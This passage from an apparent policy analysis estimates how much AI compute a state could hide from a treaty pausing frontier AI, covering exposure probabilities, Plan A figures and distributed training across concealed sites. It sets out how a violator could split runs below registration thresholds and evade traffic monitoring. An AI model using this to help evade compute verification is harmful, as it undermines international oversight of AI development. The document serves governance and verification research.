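A hidden project risks exposure from the time the state begins collecting chips. A 100-day training run alone has only a 6% chance of exposure if the yearly chance is 20%, and a 1.4% chance if it is 5%. If the state needs two or three years to buy the chips and prepare a building, most of the risk comes before the run starts.

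The yearly chance of exposure, h, would vary. Purchases and construction involve more outsiders than operation does, so h might be 30% in the first year and 10% in each of the next two. The chance of staying hidden for all three years is then 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 57%, about the same as with a constant 17%. But about 70% of the expected exposures would come in the first year, when verifiers can still prevent the training run. The risk could rise again later as the number of former employees grows.

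Verifiers also have to allow for not knowing h. If a project is equally likely to have a yearly risk of exposure of 5% or 20%, the average is 12.5%. Badly hidden projects tend to be exposed early, so a project that has survived for ten years has an 85% chance of being one with the 5% risk, and its average risk falls to about 7% a year. A long period without exposure therefore makes it less likely that a hidden project exists, but any project that has survived will probably be hard to find.

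The formula gives the chance that a project is still secret, not its size. Estimates of size are often made before any allowance for detection, as with the AI Futures Project's median of 1.5 million H100e, which comes up in the discussion of *additional research for plan a*. On that estimate, a project with a 51% chance of staying secret for three years would end the period with either 1.5 million H100e still hidden or none. Multiplying the two figures gives 765,000, which is the average of those outcomes and not an estimate of the hidden stockpile.

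### The arithmetic of layers

When layers fail independently, the chance that all of them miss a project is the product of their individual chances of missing it. In Harack and colleagues' example, a violator with a 20% chance of evading one mechanism and a 5% chance of evading another has a 1% chance of evading both. Realistic layers may be much weaker. If intelligence has a 50% chance of missing a project, satellite and power monitoring a 60% chance, and whistleblower programmes a 70% chance, the chance that all three miss it is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 21%. Together they would catch the project 79% of the time, although none would catch it more than half the time alone.

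A shared cause of failure would raise the 21% chance that all three layers miss a project. Suppose one project in five is inside a closed military base, where soldiers do the building, the base's ordinary power use hides the load, and nobody can contact an outsider. All three layers miss every such project. If their overall miss rates are still 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, they must miss the other projects with probabilities of 0.375, 0.5 and 0.625. Together they then miss 12% of those other projects and 29% of all projects. A shared assumption can have the same effect. Analysts who believed that nobody would use electromagnetic separation could have overlooked Iraq's programme in photographs, purchase records and informants' reports alike.

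Layers can also reinforce one another, which lowers the figure. Baker and colleagues cite an interviewee with chip manufacturing experience who said that changing an existing chip's design needs several approvals, so many people at the manufacturer would normally know about it. A state that sabotaged the security features on its chips to escape technical monitoring would therefore create more potential whistleblowers. Similarly, false accounts that might deceive a financial audit are riskier when the bookkeeper can report them.

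All these probabilities are for somebody outside the project finding out, and the treaty's members may not be able to act on what is found. Harack and colleagues describe a "disclosure dilemma", in which a government keeps quiet about a violation because revealing the evidence could also reveal its source. Western governments waited to announce what they knew about Fordow. At a yearly exposure rate of 20%, a rival would discover a project within three years 49% of the time. If the rival could never use half of those discoveries, the state's chance of going three years without a public accusation would rise from 51% to about 76%.

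## Published estimates of the total a state could hide

An estimate of the total a state could hide has to combine the evidence on chip supply, buildings and leaks. The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed forecasts, attempted this in July 2026 for its scenario *AI 2040*. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans in every way, and delay it until 2040. *AI 2040* calls this proposal "Plan A" and recommends it without predicting that it will happen, but presents the plan's effects as predictions.

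The plan depends on how much computing power a country could keep out of the deal. Brendan Halstead led the modelling of covert projects, according to the Japanese site Timewell. Readers quoted the main figures in online debate after the release, and some of the authors replied. Timewell found corrections and updates to the scenario's supplements dated as late as 23 September, so the figures may have changed.

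The central estimate assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently and that China begins a competent effort to divert chips one year before the deal. China could then acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% interval) without the United States getting "unambiguous evidence of violation". The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100e. One branch of the scenario assumes a smaller covert project of about 500,000 H100e, in a world with about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029.

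### From diversion to a hidden stock

In the year before the deal, China has to evade only export controls and foreign intelligence, because treaty inspections have not begun. It could collect smuggled chips, set aside chips it bought legally, or take some from its own factories.

In *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes a scenario in which two governments make a deal and begin by looking for the chips that already exist. Most are in giant data centres, some of which use as much electricity as a power plant produces. The governments would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. New chips would go only to licensed customers, and both countries would take part in the audits. Alexander reports the scenario's estimate that the governments would find 98.5% of existing chips this way. He rewrote parts of the scenario but is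 not one of its listed authors.

The last stage, the search for the covert project, lasts as long as the deal. One author pointed out in the online debate that the 1.5 million figure does not yet account for detection. This seems to conflict with the condition that the United States gets no unambiguous evidence. Most likely, the condition applies while China is acquiring the chips, and the author was talking about the years afterwards.

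"Unambiguous" is also a high standard. The United States could suspect a violation, and even be right about its approximate size, without evidence that meets that standard. The dispute over Megaspeed's missing chips shows how long such doubt can last.

### Making the figures agree

Some of the published figures are percentages and others are in H100e. They are easier to compare if each is converted using a world stock of 200 million H100e.

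| Figure | Share of world stock | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the interval | 0.1% | 200,000 |
| Covert project in the scenario branch | 0.25% | 500,000 |
| Median | 0.75% | 1.5 million |
| High end of the interval | 1.4% | 2.8 million |
| Chips that the two governments cannot trace | 1.5% | 3 million |
| Smuggled share at the end of 2025, for comparison | 3% | 6 million |

The branch describes one possible outcome, so its 500,000 H100e does not contradict the median and is well inside the interval. A smaller figure would also make sense for a project that had survived several years of searching, if large projects are easier to find.

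An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the hidden stock has a 30% chance of being 200,000 H100e, a 40% chance of being 1.5 million and a 30% chance of being 2.8 million, for an average of 1.5 million. If stocks of these sizes have an 80%, 40% and 20% chance of escaping detection, respectively, a stock that escapes has a 52% chance of being the smallest, and the average falls to about 1 million.

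The median lies exactly halfway between 0.1% and 1.4%, which is unusual because estimates of illicit activity usually have a long upper tail. In Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, the median is about 2.3 times the low end, and the high end is about 2.4 times the median. If this estimate had that shape with the same interval, its median would be √(0.1 × 1.4), or 0.37%, which is about 750,000 H100e. The published figures instead imply that China has a one-in-ten chance of getting less than about a seventh of the median. The modellers may have thought that a diversion effort could easily fail almost completely, or the interval and the median may come from different versions of the model.

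Alexander's figure of 1.5% for untraced chips is twice the median and slightly above the high end of the interval. He may have rounded the high end. But some untraced chips would be outside China's covert project, with small companies or in countries with poor records. If about half were in the project, his figure would match the median. A third possibility is that the 1.5% is a share of chips, while the interval is a share of computing power. Old and weak chips are probably the hardest to trace. China has about 18% of the world's chips but only about 10% of its computing power, and if the untraced chips were similarly weak, 1.5% of chips would be about 0.8% of computing power.

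The world stock of 200 million is a forecast. An earlier compute forecast, written for AI 2027 by Romeo Dean, who also co-wrote the scenario, put the stock at about 10 million H100e in March 2025 and had it growing 2.25-fold a year, to 100 million in December 2027. One more year of growth at that rate gives 225 million, close to the scenario's figure. The earlier forecast has been slightly low so far, since it implies about 18 million at the end of 2025, when cumulative sales had reached about 20 million. If sales instead kept doubling every nine months, the total at the start of 2029 would be nearly 350 million, and the same 0.75% would be 2.6 million H100e.

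### What the two main assumptions contribute

The one-year head start matters because so many chips are recent. If the stock grows 2.25-fold a year and reaches 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, it would have been about 89 million a year earlier. Manufacturers would make about 111 million H100e during the head start, and China could reach the median by diverting 1.4% of them. A second year of preparation would add only about 49 million H100e, or 44%, to the production China could draw on. A longer head start helps mainly by letting smugglers work more slowly and attract less attention.

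To have any head start, China has to expect a deal. Negotiations that went on in public for a year would provide the warning.

The assumption of "competent US execution" probably does more to keep the estimate low. Smugglers had already moved about 3% of the world's AI computing power into China by the end of 2025, more than twice the high end of the interval. The estimate therefore depends on the United States doing much better than it has so far.

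Some of the necessary rules now exist. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes the US export rule of November 2026, which requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments monthly. Malaysia and Singapore appear in many of the known smuggling cases, so the rule covers important routes, but ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce it.

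The published interval assumes that the United States performs competently, so it leaves out the chance of a poor performance. An analyst might accept the published median of 1.5 million H100e for China if the United States performs competently, but expect 6 million if it performs badly. If the analyst thought both equally likely, the expected total would be 3.75 million, which is above the high end of the interval.

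### Recalculating from observed smuggling

The 6 million figure comes from assuming that smuggled chips stay at 3% of the world's stock until 2029. The smuggled total would have to grow about ninefold from Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e. That is possible, since Epoch AI's estimates for 2024 and 2025 imply that the yearly amount tripled. But if smuggling continued at the 2025 rate of 480,000 H100e a year, the total would reach only about 2.1 million by the start of 2029, which is 1% of the expected stock and within the interval.

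The 6 million figure probably overstates what China could hide through smuggling, even if the 3% share holds. It includes every chip smuggled since the trade began, and some of them will have been resold, broken or put into data centres that outsiders know about. If China began setting smuggled chips aside only a year before the deal, it would have roughly 3 million. Many private owners would also have little reason to join a secret state project, and their government might prefer to declare their chips.

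China could also reach the median without smuggling, by leaving some of its own chips out of its declaration. If it still had 10% of the world's computing power in 2029, its stock would be about 20 million H100e, and it would need to omit 7.5% of that. Foreign sales records would expose some of the omissions, but they do not cover chips made in Chinese factories.

The same omission would have been much more conspicuous in 2026. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies were renting the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s abroad for frontier work in November, and that rented chips made up roughly a fifth of China's supply. This implies a total supply of at least 6 million H100e, about 4.8 million of it inside China. To hide 1.5 million H100e, China would have had to omit almost a third of the chips on its territory. In April, ChinaTalk had put the rented share at more than a third. It lowered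 that estimate after building a new model, so these totals could easily change again.

For a deal that began in November 2026, the project's percentages would be a better guide than its H100e figure. If the world had about 48 million H100e by then, which is an extrapolation from sales, the interval would run from 48,000 to 670,000 H100e, with a median of 360,000. One author argued for an early start partly because covert projects are more worrying once AI is speeding up AI research. Growth in the stock is another reason to start early, because diverting the same percentage of a smaller stock would produce fewer hidden chips.

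The estimate is much less informative about an American violation. If the United States had 72% of a stock of 200 million H100e, it could hide 1.4 million by omitting 1% of its chips. "Competent US execution" would not protect against this. China and other countries would need to do their own tracing, but most of the sales records would belong to American companies.

### The covert project after the deal

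China would still have to house and power the acquired chips. The median stock of 1.5 million H100e would need about 860 megawatts, including cooling and other overhead, at the efficiency Epoch AI projects for Google's Omaha site in 2028. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might conceal a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, so the median stock would fill 15 to 150 such sites.

If each of 15 sites independently had a 90% chance of escaping detection, the chance that all of them escaped would be only 21%. The 500,000 H100e in the scenario branch would need five sites, and the chance that all five escaped would be 59%. China could also keep some chips in storage, where they would use no power but do no training. The amount of compute China could acquire is therefore an upper limit on what it could run, and perhaps a generous one.

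Readers worried that a covert project could overtake everyone else during a long pause. One author replied that this would follow only if verifiers could catch a project while it was diverting chips but never afterwards. The author expected to be very confident by 2040 that no covert project existed, because of better technology such as lie detectors and ways of checking what an AI system is doing without revealing private data. Without these, the author was less sure, but still thought verifiers would very likely find a project of 500,000 H100e.

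The four historical programmes in the previous section give some support for this, but four cases are too few to settle it. Their exposure rate of about 14% a year would leave a project a 19% chance of staying secret from 2029 to 2040. Verifiers would need a rate of about 19% a year to have a 90% chance of finding it by then. Both rates are well within the uncertainty of an estimate based on four cases. Lie detectors might raise the exposure rate.

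Hidden chips would also wear out, and the deal would make them difficult to replace. At an assumed failure rate of 5% a year, a stock of 1.5 million H100e would shrink to about 850,000 by 2040, or to about 470,000 at an assumed 10%. The declared stock would be growing in the meantime, so the covert project's share of the world's computing power would fall faster than its chip count.

The paper predicts that the covert project will make slow progress mainly because it has so little compute. In the branch, the project has 500,000 H100e, while declared projects use about half of the world's 200 million H100e for AI research and development, or about 200 times as much.

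The ratio for any single declared project would be smaller. If five companies shared the 100 million equally, each would have 40 times as much as the covert project; if 30 shared it, each would have about seven times as much. But the scenario aims for dozens of companies at the frontier and requires them to publish their research, so in practice the covert project would be competing with all of them together. The covert project could read their publications too, and how much that would help depends on the extent to which better methods can substitute for chips.

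### Objections and the authors' replies

One reader argued that 1.5 million H100e is dangerous no matter how much compute anyone else has. By this reader's calculation, it supplies 1.5 million to 6 million petaFLOP/s (a petaFLOP/s is 10^15 operations per second), and one petaFLOP/s is enough to simulate a human brain. The reader argued that a secret project could run a simulated brain at 100 times normal speed, giving it 25 years of experience in three months, and then train thousands of copies in different subjects.

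Nobody knows how to simulate a brain in this way, and estimates of the computing power required differ by orders of magnitude. An author replied that the problem of algorithms is a reason to favour Plan A. Because covert projects benefit from leaked methods but still lack chips, the plan lets declared compute grow and tightly limits progress in algorithms. This reply explains why a covert project would fall behind, but it does not show that 1.5 million H100e would be too little to build something dangerous.

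Another objection to Plan A, from Tom Davidson, is that it adds "dry tinder". Companies would own large numbers of declared chips that the deal bars them from using for the most dangerous research, and could quickly redirect them if the deal collapsed. Estimates of hidden compute don't include these chips, because they are declared. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026), a list of topics for further research, mentions this criticism and suggests studying a version of the plan that mainly limits compute instead of algorithms, which Larsen thinks would be easier to enforce.

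Participants in the debate disagreed about whether a world with less compute would be safer from covert projects. One alternative to Plan A would dismantle the chip supply chain. A hidden project with 100,000 chips would give a state little strategic advantage under Plan A, because others would have far more chips, but it might be the most powerful project in the world under the alternative. One participant countered that a state would have to build robots, weapons and more chips to turn a powerful AI into physical power, and that rivals would notice this more easily in a world without much advanced computing. The disagreement is partly about whether an AI in a few secret buildings could do decisive harm before its owner built anything visible.

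Friedman raises the objection most directly relevant to the numbers in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. The plan seeks declarations and monitoring equipment for about 99% of the world's AI compute. Friedman points out that its "trustless" verification still requires each side to trust the other's initial declaration, the inspectors, their equipment and the rules for judging evidence. According to the project's own assessment of verification, many of the essential systems also do not exist yet.

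Small errors in the initial declarations would have a large effect. With a world stock of 200 million H100e, an error of one percentage point is 2 million H100e, more than the median estimate of China's hidden stock. At the end of 2025, public data linked only 78% of the world's AI computing power to a named company. Treaty inspectors with access to company records would trace much more. But tracing 97% instead of 98.5% would double the untraced amount, and nobody has tested an inventory of this kind to that precision.

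The team does not claim much precision either. Larsen says many members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing, and that they remain substantially uncertain. He thinks further work could considerably improve the analysis. A single median does not show how far apart the members were, so publishing each member's estimate would help readers judge the median.

### Comparing the estimates

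The published figures measure different things, so the largest is not necessarily the most pessimistic.

| Estimate | Date it applies to | Amount and unit | Layers assumed | Is detection counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koopmanschap and Barten, missing chips | End of 2025 | About 1 million H100e | Production and ownership records | No |
| Koopmanschap and Barten, one concealed site | 2026 | 10,000–100,000 H100e | Satellite images and energy records, against active concealment | Yes, by judgement |
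| Epoch AI, smuggling | End of 2025 | 660,000 H100e (90% interval 290,000–1.6 million) | Export controls, no treaty | Only to add undiscovered smuggling |
| Plan A, chips China could acquire | Start of a deal in 2029 | 0.1%–1.4% of world compute (80% interval), median about 1.5 million H100e | Competent US measures against diversion | While acquiring the chips, not afterwards |
| Plan A, one branch of the story | 2029 | About 500,000 H100e | The scenario's deal | An assumption, not an estimate |
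| Astral Codex Ten, untraced chips | Start of a deal | 1.5% of existing chips | Searches of large data centres and customer records | Only for tracing chips |

The million missing chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis were about 5% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. The same share of 200 million chips would be 10 million, nearly seven times the Plan A median. The two estimates may be compatible, since Koopmanschap and Barten count chips that the records don't account for, while the Plan A figure is for chips a particular state could obtain in secret.

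### Errors to look for

- An analyst may carry a figure to another year without adjusting it. A stock of 1.5 million H100e would be 0.75% of the world's total in the 2029 scenario, but was about 3% in November 2026.

- Two percentages may have different denominators. Epoch AI's smuggled chips are about 3% of the world's computing power and a third of China's, and a reader who confused the two would be wrong by a factor of ten.

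- Detection is easy to count twice. The Plan A estimate already assumes that China avoids clear exposure while acquiring its chips. If acquisition takes up the first year of the previous section's three-year example, an analyst should apply only the 10% risks of the two later years, which raises the chance of secrecy from 57% to 81%.

- Adding smuggled chips to the 1.5 million would also be double counting, because a covert project would probably get some of its chips from smugglers.

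- The ends of an interval are not limits. The 80% interval leaves a 10% chance that China acquires more than 1.4%, even if the United States performs competently.

- Several figures may come from one source. The 98.5%, the 99% and the interval of 0.1% to 1.4% all describe the AI Futures Project's plan or its model, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

- The number format can change the result without changing the hardware. The reader's range of 1.5 million to 6 million petaFLOP/s probably runs from ordinary 16-bit operations to 8-bit operations with the speed gained by skipping zeros, and a training estimate that used the higher figure would be four times too large.

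- A national total is not a cluster. Dividing 1.5 million H100e among 15 sites leaves only 100,000 at each.

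## Converting hidden chips into a training run, on one site or many

A state with 1.5 million hidden H100e spread across 15 sites may be able to train one model on all of them, or it may be limited to the 100,000 at a single site. The table shows the simplest case, in which all the chips are at one site and work on the same run, at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation.

| Hidden chips (H100e) | FLOP in 100 days | FLOP in 740 days | Known model near the 100-day figure |
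|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^25 | DeepSeek-V3, 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 10,000 | 3.4 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^26 | Llama 3.1-405B, 3.8 × 10^25 |
| 100,000 | 3.4 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^27 | Grok 3, about 4 × 10^26 |
| 500,000 | 1.7 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^28 | Four times Grok 3 |
| 1.5 million | 5.1 × 10^27 | 3.8 × 10^28 | Thirteen times Grok 3 |

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) is the source of the figure for xAI's Grok 3, and it puts GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. On these assumptions, 10,000 H100s could match that total in two months. Grok 4 probably used somewhat more compute than Grok 3. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the largest internet-based runs of the time at 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1,000 times less than Grok 4, which implies that Grok 4 used at most about 6 × 10^26 FLOP.

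Newer models do not always use more compute. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, used 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about a sixth of Grok 3's total. As methods improve, a hidden project could do more with the same chips than these comparisons suggest.

### Run length, utilisation and experiments

The 740-day column uses Rahman's estimate of the longest run a developer would attempt under a strict treaty. If chips and methods are improving quickly, a developer who starts today can finish behind a rival who waits for better ones. Rahman takes the longest sensible run from a formula by Epoch AI:

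T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The terms are the yearly growth rates, on a logarithmic scale, of hardware performance per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending. At recent rates, T is about four and a half months. If a treaty slowed growth to 6%, 50% and 3% a year, T would be 740 days, and a hidden project could do 7.4 times as much computation as in 100 days. But at the 14% yearly exposure rate from the four historical programmes, the chance of staying hidden throughout the run would fall from 96% for 100 days to 74% for 740 days.

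A secret project could also get much less from its chips than the table suggests. Meta had 419 hardware failures in 54 days while training Llama 3.1-405B on 16,384 H100s. At that rate, a project with 10,000 chips would have almost 500 failures in 100 days. If slow repairs reduced utilisation to 30%, the compute in the training run would fall by a quarter. Berg and Ho point out that developers also need experiments and trial runs before a large increase in scale. A state that spent half its chip time on these would have only half the compute left for the final run.

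Training at 8 bits instead of 16, as Berg and Ho assume, would double the run.

Utilisation, numerical precision, training time and the share of chip time spent on experiments matter as much as the number of chips. With 30% utilisation and half the chip time spent on experiments, 10,000 H100s perform 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, less than GPT-4 needed. With 8-bit training at 40% utilisation for 740 days and no experiments, they perform 5.1 × 10^26 FLOP, about 40 times as much and more than Grok 3 needed.

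### Why training needs fast links

Developers usually give each group of chips its own copy of the model and its own share of the data. After every step, the groups exchange gradients, which are proposed changes to the model's parameters (the numbers it learns). Averaging the gradients keeps all the copies identical. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes chips updating one another several times a second. According to Rahman, modern data centres use links of 400 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) or more.

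If each site sends and receives one full update per synchronisation, the bandwidth it needs is roughly

bandwidth = 2 × N × b / (H × t)

N is the number of parameters, b the number of bits sent per parameter, H the number of steps between synchronisations and t the length of a step in seconds. Conventional training synchronises at every step, so H is 1.

DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication" training), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, makes H much larger. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps on its own data. The sites then average the changes to their copies and use the result to update a shared model, from which they all continue. Epoch AI notes that the original experiments went up to 500 steps between synchronisations with only a small loss of performance.

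DiLoCo sends each update all at once. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, sends one part of the model at a time while the chips continue training. It also compresses the updates to 4 bits per parameter, compared with 32 in the simplest method.

For DeepSeek-V3, these changes would reduce the bandwidth each site needs about 4,000-fold. The model has 671 billion parameters, and Epoch AI calculates that its training took about 235,000 steps. If sites synchronised at every step at 32 bits, over home connections that upload 60 megabits per second (Mbit/s), training would take about 5,000 years. Finishing in 100 days would allow only 37 seconds per step, so each site would need about 1,200 Gbit/s of bandwidth. Synchronising every 500 steps at 4 bits would reduce this to about 290 Mbit/s, assuming that the sites can communicate and train at the same time.

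Bandwidth needs also grow more slowly than the compute used in the run. Under the usual rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, a run with 100 times the compute trains a model only ten times larger, so each synchronisation transfers ten times as much data.

### The largest distributed runs so far

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between large companies that train across several data centres and communities that pool many small machines over the internet. A state with ten secret sites of 10,000 H100e each would more closely resemble the companies. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a larger 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. But most of the largest published distributed runs come from communities.

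In May 2026, Rahman identified Covenant-72B as the largest published run based on DiLoCo. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Covenant-72B* how volunteers trained this 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections. Each volunteer supplied at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, synchronised with the others every 30 steps, and compressed each update more than 146-fold.

Covenant-72B was about as good as Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data centre on almost twice as much text. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's model, but did worse on HellaSwag, a test of common sense (80.6% against 84.3%). The training data and methods also differed, as Lidin and colleagues acknowledge, so better data could have made up for a loss caused by distributed training.

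Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which 1,000 H100s in one building could perform in two weeks. A state that used 100,000 hidden H100e across several sites for 100 days would be attempting a run about 700 times larger.

Epoch AI finds that communities' largest training runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. It still doubts that communities will reach the frontier this decade, mainly because they cannot collect enough chips. A state with a large hidden stockpile would not have that problem, so we can infer little from this forecast about what a state could do.

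Google has tested a setup closer to that of a state with a few large sites. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States with links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. Its method was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation over the same distances. The model was small, but the test shows that a few distant data centres can train a model together without special cables.

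### How much compute distribution wastes

Copies of a model that train separately drift apart, and averaging them discards some of what each has learned. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on the loss, the error that training tries to reduce. Using eight copies instead of conventional training raised the loss by 3.9% for a model with 35 million parameters and by 1.1% for one with 2.4 billion. With two copies, the larger model did slightly better than under conventional training.

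Even a small rise in loss can be expensive to make up. From these results, Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight wastes as much as cutting the compute by a factor of 1.5. A simple extrapolation gives a factor of 6 for 10,000 sites. The same extrapolation gives

compute penalty = k^0.195

for k sites, or about 1.6 for ten sites and 2.5 for a hundred. Scher and Thiergart's example assumed a penalty of only 1.3 for 20 sites, where this formula gives 1.8. Their 100,000 H100s would then perform the equivalent of 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days instead of 2.6 × 10^26.

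The penalty for splitting training across only a few sites may be smaller. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), Google researchers trained models of up to 9 billion parameters on eight separate groups of chips. At the largest size, the distributed model averaged 68.0% on text tests and 55.3% on image tests, compared with 67.8% and 56.2% for the conventionally trained model. A smaller model did slightly worse with 16 groups than with eight.

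There is more agreement that efficiency falls as the number of sites grows. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) cites several papers that found that the loss grew with more sites or longer intervals when total compute stayed the same. How quickly it grows is uncertain. For 625 sites, the extrapolation gives a penalty of 3.5, while Rahman's simulator gives 6.6.

### Many small unregistered nodes

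Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which drafted the 2025 treaty with the 16-H100 limit on unregistered clusters. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) considers a developer who secretly collects thousands of chips, divides them into nodes too small to require registration, and trains one model across all of them.

The treaty's definition of a cluster was meant to prevent this. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in one place, if the bandwidth between them exceeds 25 Gbit/s, or if they work together on the same job. The bandwidth threshold is higher than the speed of almost any internet connection outside a data centre, so ordinary users would not break the rule by accident. It is also lower than the speed of the links between AI chips, and the hope was that connections below it would be useless for training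 a dangerous model.

DiLoCo lets sites train a model together over much slower connections. In Google's simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model trained across eight sites, conventional training needed 198 Gbit/s of bandwidth, while DiLoCo needed 0.84 Gbit/s. A distributed run would still be illegal because its chips work together, but inspectors who found one node might be unable to prove that it belonged to a larger network.

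Rahman's simulator estimates what such a network could achieve, assuming nodes of at most 16 H100e, connections of 100 Mbit/s and 740 days of training. It also accounts for a second source of waste. A small node has too little memory for a large model, so the developer may have to keep training a model that is too small for the available compute. The fifth column shows how much well-planned compute on one site would produce an equally good model.

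| Nodes | Total H100e | Hardware cost | FLOP after distribution losses | After also allowing for model size | Days for one site to match the fourth column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 540 | $31 million | 1.0 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^24 | 274 |
| 101 | 1,600 | $91 million | 2.1 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^24 | 191 |
| 625 | 9,900 | $441 million | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 113 |
| 4,706 | 75,000 | $3.8 billion | 1.0 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 19 |

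The last column assumes the same chips and number format at 40% utilisation. In the bottom row, one site could match two years of distributed training in less than three weeks. This is probably because the nodes in that row have to share a model between them, so they spend most of their time waiting for the network.

The results for large networks are the least certain. Rahman based the main efficiency factors on experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion parameters, then extrapolated to up to 250 times as many copies. More pessimistic assumptions about sharing a model between nodes roughly halve the useful compute at 2,000 nodes. The simulator also assumes unlimited fresh training data, which favours the violator, but newer methods could improve on those it models. The conclusion that small networks can exceed a low threshold is more certain, since two nodes are enough for 10^24 FLOP,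 the draft treaty's limit.

### Countermeasures and their limits

MIRI's main proposal is to require registration of clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Some chips have a lot of memory for their computing power, so a node could stay below the original compute limit and still hold a fairly large model. According to Rahman, adding the memory limit would cut the largest model a node could hold from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion, and the violator would need about five times as many nodes for a model of equal quality. Rahman estimates that this would raise the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run by roughly 50%, while MIRI says the cost of training a frontier-scale model would nearly double.

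Limiting bandwidth between sites would hinder a hidden training run more, if the limit could be enforced. In the simulator, cutting bandwidth from 100 to 10 Mbit/s raises the hardware cost of 10^25 FLOP from $31 million to $2.8 billion. But Rahman rejects bandwidth limits because a fast connection costs little compared with the chips and governments cannot audit every broadband customer.

Monitoring internet traffic does not look promising either. Rahman expects each node to use less than 40 Mbit/s, which is within the range of ordinary household connections, and most traffic is encrypted. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests enlisting internet providers to look for suspicious transfers but accepts that competent violators could evade detection. Traffic between a few large sites might be easier to recognise because it would be heavier and continue for months. If the suspected violator is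 a state, however, the providers may answer to its government.

Rahman places more hope in chip registries, challenge inspections and whistleblowers. Distributing a training run wastes compute, so a violator needs more chips, which makes a registry especially useful. Somebody must also install and maintain each additional node. If each of 4,706 nodes had a one-in-10,000 chance of discovery each year, and the discoveries were independent, there would be a 61% chance that somebody found at least one within two years.

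MIRI concludes from this that such an operation is highly unlikely to stay secret. However, Rahman rates none of the countermeasures above "medium" against a state, and rates whistleblower programmes "low". Rahman argues that the countermeasures work in combination, but this depends on how independent their failures are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps improving, large runs could become physically undetectable within a decade.

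### How far distribution raises the largest hidden run

Splitting chips among sites helps only a state that has more chips than it can hide in one place. If a state can conceal all of its 100,000 H100e in one building, splitting them among ten sites reduces the 100-day run from 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP to the equivalent of 2.2 × 10^26 and, under the earlier staffing assumptions, nearly doubles the workforce. But if the largest site it can conceal holds 10,000 H100e, using ten such sites instead of one raises the run from 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP to the equivalent of 2.2 × 10^26, more than sixfold.

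The table below assumes that each site holds 100,000 H100e, the upper end of Koopmanschap and Barten's range for a concealed site, and independently has a 90% chance of escaping detection. It uses Epoch AI's extrapolated penalty.

| Sites | Total H100e | Equivalent FLOP in 100 days | Chance that all stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 3.4 × 10^26 | 90% |
| 3 | 300,000 | 8.3 × 10^26 | 73% |
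| 6 | 600,000 | 1.4 × 10^27 | 53% |
| 15 | 1.5 million | 3.0 × 10^27 | 21% |

A state that wanted at least an even chance of keeping every site secret could use six sites, and its largest training run would be about four times as large as one site could do. If each site had a 95% chance of escaping detection, the state could use 13 sites and do a run about eight times as large as one site could. At 80%, it could use only three sites, and its largest run would be 2.4 times as large as one site could do.

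The state might accept worse odds if it expected the training run to continue after inspectors found one site. Google designed Decoupled DiLoCo to keep training when some chips fail, so shutting down one site would not necessarily stop a run that used it. Rahman therefore recommends that inspectors visit all suspected sites at the same time. Evidence from one site could also lead inspectors to the others, and the state would have to decide whether to keep those running during the search.

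Thousands of tiny nodes are a poor substitute for a few larger sites. Under the same penalty formula, 75,000 H100e at ten sites could do the equivalent of 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, more than Rahman's 4,706 nodes could do in two years. A state would have reason to use the tiny nodes only if verifiers could reliably find sites of several thousand chips. Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that verifiers can do this when a state is actively hiding the sites.

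## How algorithmic progress changes what hidden compute can do

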